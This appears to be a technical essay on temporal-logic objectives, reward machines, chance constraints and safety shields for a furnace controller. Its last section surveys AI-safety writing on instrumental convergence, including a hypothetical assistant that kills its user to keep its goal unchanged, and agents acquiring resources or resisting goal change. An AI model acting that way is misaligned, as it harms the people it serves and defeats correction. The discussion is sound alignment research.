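A policy's value is its expected score. For G_λ ¬*dmg* with λ = 0.99, the value is 0.91 at a damage risk of 0.001 per minute and 0.99 at 0.0001, so the two risk levels no longer tie. These values are 1 − λ times the ordinary discounted returns. Discounted LTL therefore ranks policies for this invariant exactly as the reward of 1 per intact minute does, and below the same thresholds the controller still lets the worn valve drift.

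The nested operators behave less predictably. A run's score for F_λ G_λ *band* is the highest value of any unbroken stretch in the band, where a stretch that starts at minute n and lasts m minutes is worth λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). G_λ F_λ *band* is the negation of F_λ G_λ ¬*band*, so its score depends on the worst unbroken stretch outside the band. The table compares three plants at λ = 0.99.

| Plant | Limit average | F_λ G_λ *band* | G_λ F_λ *band* |
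|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the band only in the last minute of every 100 | 0.99 | 0.630 | 0.996 |
| In the band only in the first minute of every 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.376 |
| In the band for minutes 0–98, never again | 0 | 0.630 | 0.630 |

The first two plants tie under ordinary LTL but get different scores under either discounted formula. However, the discounted stability condition gives the first and third plants the same score, because both start with 99 minutes in the band and nothing afterwards adds to the score. The discounted recurrence condition gives those two plants different scores, but it ranks the third plant, which loses its setpoint permanently, above the second, which keeps returning briefly.

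Discounting also gives credit for goals that contradict each other. Suppose the controller can hold the temperature until it opens the furnace for service, which takes the plant out of the band permanently. No run satisfies both "always in the band" and "eventually out of it". With a common discount factor, opening the furnace after n minutes scores the lower of 1 − λⁿ and λⁿ. At λ = 0.99 the best wait is 69 minutes, which scores about 0.5. At λ = 0.999 it is 693 minutes, so the controller needs a longer counter as λ rises.

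### An exact reward machine for equal discounts

Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that if every operator in a formula has the same λ, a finite reward machine with discount factor λ gives every run a return equal to its score. They build the machine from the formula's parts.

For a single proposition p, the machine reads the first label. If p holds, it gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step, for a discounted total of 1. Otherwise it gives 0 at every step. To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. For "next", the machine waits one step and gives a reward of 0 on that step.

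"Or" is harder because the return must equal the larger of two totals, but rewards must be given before it is known which total will be larger. The combined machine runs both component machines side by side and stores the difference between their totals so far, divided by λⁿ after n steps. It sets its rewards so that its total always equals the larger of the two totals so far. All rewards from step n onwards can add up to at most λⁿ. Once the stored difference reaches 1, the machine that is behind can never overtake the other, so the combined machine drops it and follows the other. Only finitely many differences can occur, since within any set of states that a component machine can revisit, its reward is constantly 0 or constantly 1 − λ.

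"Eventually φ" means "φ now, or in one step, or in two steps", and so on without end. The construction starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops the copies that can no longer affect the result. For G_λ ¬*dmg*, this produces a familiar machine that gives a reward of 1 − λ for each minute before damage and nothing afterwards.

This is consistent with the theorem that no translation of invariants into discounted rewards preserves optimality, because the machine exactly reproduces the discounted formula, which can rank policies differently from the original formula.

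With different discount factors, a finite memory may not be enough. Suppose the plant starts cold and takes a random number of minutes k₀ to reach the band. The controller then holds the temperature for k₁ minutes and shuts the plant down for good. The goal combines "eventually always in the band", with factors λ₁ and λ₂, and "eventually shut down", with factor λ₂. If λ₁ is the smaller factor, the run scores

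$$\min\bigl\{\lambda_1^{k_0}(1-\lambda_2^{k_1}),\;\lambda_2^{k_0+k_1}\bigr\}.$$

With λ₁ = 0.98 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best k₁ is about 69 minutes if the plant was warm from the start and about 132 minutes if warming it took 100 minutes. The controller must therefore remember how long the warm-up took, which can be any length of time. A finite-memory policy can still come arbitrarily close to the best value, and a PAC-MDP guarantee exists for both kinds of discounted formula. But Alur, Bastani and colleagues list computing optimal policies exactly with mixed discount factors as an open problem, even when the designer knows every transition probability.

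### Formulas that expire

Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL keeps formulas either true or false but makes each operator expire at random. They turn a formula into a small decision process with an accepting and a rejecting end state. Joining it to the environment gives an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. In one example, an agent on a 25-cell grid has to reach a red cell without touching blue and then reach a green cell. The joined MDP has 98 states.

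The policies it produces favour speed, because an early success leaves less time for an operator to expire. Suppose the plant has to reach the band without damage, ¬*dmg* U *band*. As before, gentle heating succeeds in a given minute with probability 0.5 and causes damage with probability 0.01. Full power succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise causes damage. Without expiry, gentle heating is better, because it eventually succeeds with probability 0.98, compared with 0.95 for full power. If the operator expires with probability θ per minute, the value of gentle heating is 0.5/(0.51 + 0.49θ), apart from a factor common to both choices. Full power is better once θ exceeds about 1/30. An average window of 20 minutes (θ = 0.05) therefore makes full power the better choice, and the designer who set the window may not notice that this raises the risk of damage from about 2% to 5%.

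Alur, Bastani and colleagues object that geometric LTL has unclear semantics for nested operators. Suppose, for example, that both operators in "always eventually in the band" expire with probability 0.01 per minute. Under the construction of Littman and colleagues, the three plants in the table then succeed with probabilities 0.994, 0.503 and 0.814. The third plant scores so high because "always" can expire before "eventually" does and before the temperature has returned to the band, which counts as success.

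*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* gives a translation into ordinary LTL that requires "eventually" to be true in every minute until "always" expires, including the last. In the third plant, "eventually" is false from minute 99 on, so the plant's score drops to 0.630. A designer who nests these operators should check which version the software implements.

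### A reward beneath a constraint

An operator can also avoid a common scale for damage and fuel. Kalagarla and colleagues distinguish "hard" requirements, such as safety, from "soft" ones, such as fuel use. Among the policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, they look for one with the highest discounted reward. They chose discounting because a long-run average can neglect what happens early in a mission. (The average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues makes the opposite choice.)

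For a known MDP, they solve the problem with a mixed-integer linear program, which optimises a linear quantity with some variables restricted to whole numbers. One set of variables tracks how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A second set tracks whether the policy satisfies the formula. Binary variables link the two sets so that both describe the same policy.

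For the plant, G ¬*dmg* ∧ GF *check* could be the hard requirement and low fuel use the soft one. But if every way of heating carries some risk of damage, no policy that heats the plant meets the hard requirement with probability 1.

A weaker constraint requires the system to stay safe over a finite period with at least some probability α. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* minimises expected cost under this constraint. The designer first computes the safest policy and, if its safety probability is below α, has to lower α. Safety over a run is a product of per-step terms, while cost is a sum, so the controller needs an extra bit that records whether the run is still safe.

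Suppose a low-fuel policy uses 100 units of fuel a day and avoids damage with probability 0.98, while a careful policy uses 200 and avoids it with probability 0.999. If these are the only two policies and the threshold α is 0.99, the solution that uses the least fuel is to choose between them randomly each morning, running the careful policy with probability 0.53, for an average of 153 units a day. Some operators would find this hard to defend after an accident on a day when the low-fuel policy was running. They could instead require every day's policy to meet the threshold, which here would use 47 more units a day.

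### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the plant carries it out and blocks any that could break an invariant. To build one, the designer starts with all the states that satisfy the invariant and deletes every state that has no action certain to keep the plant inside the set. Each deletion may leave other states without such an action, so the designer repeats the process until there are no more states to delete. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the plant inside the set.

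In the four-state plant with the furnace door, both ways of heating from *cold* can cause damage, so the shield excludes *cold* from the safe states. It also excludes *warm*, because locking the door from there can lead back to *cold*. Only *locked* remains, and a plant that starts cold has no permitted action. If the plant can also safely leave the furnace off in *cold*, all three undamaged states are safe, but the shield permits only that option from *cold*, so a plant that starts cold avoids damage but never warms up.

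Permitting a risk of up to 2% per action lets the controller start heating gently and blocks full power. However, a limit on each action doesn't keep the total risk low over time, since a risk of 1% every minute makes damage almost certain within a day. In this plant the total risk happens to stay at about 2.4%, because the controller stops heating once the door is locked.

Gao and colleagues instead set the limit over a period. They look for a set of states such that, starting from any state in it, the controller can stay in the set for N steps with probability at least ε. Here too, they have to repeat the check after removing states. If they remove temperatures above 21.5 degrees as too risky, a run from 21 degrees that briefly reaches 21.6 counts as a failure, and 21 degrees may have to be removed too. For discrete states, their algorithm finishes after finitely many rounds. They tested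 the approach on motion planning and climate regulation.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines the idea with reinforcement learning. A policy that takes only permitted actions never leaves the safe region, by induction on the number of steps. The agent maximises its reward inside the region and tries to return when outside it, much as it would under a reactive maintenance goal. However, the agent has to learn the region's boundary, and the paper notes that the learned boundary does not guarantee safety by itself. If the agent has never seen a rare failure, it may not learn to block the action that causes it.

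### Goals that are never finished

Some writers on AI safety worry about what a very capable agent would do to meet its goal. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent would find certain intermediate aims useful for a wide range of final goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the standard argument to Omohundro, Bostrom, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and proposes treating such aims as structural features to manage rather than failures to eliminate.

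*From the MIRI Blog: Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* describes a formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that makes the part about resources precise. The model predicts that agents trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means, and that they won't leave humans alone unless their utility function assigns value to the regions where humans live. The formula G *band* assigns value only to the temperature.

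These arguments apply to goals of all kinds. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There is only one goal or drive* discusses a thought experiment with an invariant, in which an AI assistant must make sure that its user is never double-booked. The assistant might kill the user to stop them from changing its goal, or because a dead user has no appointments to clash. In the second case, as with the furnace that nobody lights, the assistant satisfies the formula by removing the situation the formula was about. The author calls the story silly and accepts its conclusion, but thinks the usual reasoning for that conclusion is backwards.

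The mathematics of "always" supports the worry only in some cases. If an agent can already satisfy G ¬*dmg* with probability 1, more resources can't raise its score. If every available policy leaves a constant risk of damage per minute, even one in a billion, they all score 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer ones.

The incentive is strongest for an agent that can keep lowering the risk. Suppose it could use resources to make the risk of damage start at 1% and halve every minute. The plant would then survive forever with probability 0.98, compared with 0 for a constant risk of one in a billion per minute. Under G ¬*dmg* the agent should choose the falling risk, however many resources that takes and whoever else needs them. With a discounted reward at γ = 0.99 it should choose the constant risk, which gives a return within 0.00001 of the maximum of 100. A finite MDP with a fixed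 positional policy can't produce endlessly falling risks, so this case is outside the models to which the theorems about LTL apply.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025), which builds on proposals from 2017 and 2018, proposes goals modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a range. A homeostatic goal has a target, and too much is as bad as too little. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* also argues against objectives to "maximise forever", which lack natural stopping conditions. It argues that combining several concerns in one weighted sum still lets an agent pursue the easiest one and neglect the rest. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) provides multi-objective, multi-agent grid-world benchmarks that test bounded objectives of this kind.

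A temperature setpoint is already homeostatic, since extra heat doesn't help. But a bounded target doesn't limit how certain the agent wants to be of meeting it. A commenter on *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* raises a related objection about an agent that looks after a bin of paperclips. The commenter argues that other goals, such as eating lunch, need not distract the agent from building an impenetrable fortress around the bin, because it can eat while a subagent builds. The respondent concedes that this is plausible, and claims only that understanding homeostasis is necessary, not sufficient.

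Pihlakas has also suggested ranking objectives in two tiers, with safety objectives acting as a constraint on performance objectives. The agent could still trade safety objectives off against each other, in a risk-averse way. This is close to maximizing a reward subject to a constraint, and it needs the same care when no policy can meet the constraint.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. It argues that avoiding catastrophe under such an objective requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also yields valuable outcomes.

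A time limit weakens the agent's incentive to secure the distant future, but it also makes maintenance worse. At λ = 0.99, the agent gains little from protecting the plant beyond the first 459 minutes, so it may leave a worn valve alone when the damage is likely to come later.

A probability threshold directly limits how much certainty the agent has reason to seek. If the agent must avoid damage today with probability at least 0.99, it gains nothing by raising that probability to 0.9999. Any fuel reward it maximizes subject to this constraint still has no such limit unless the designer sets one.
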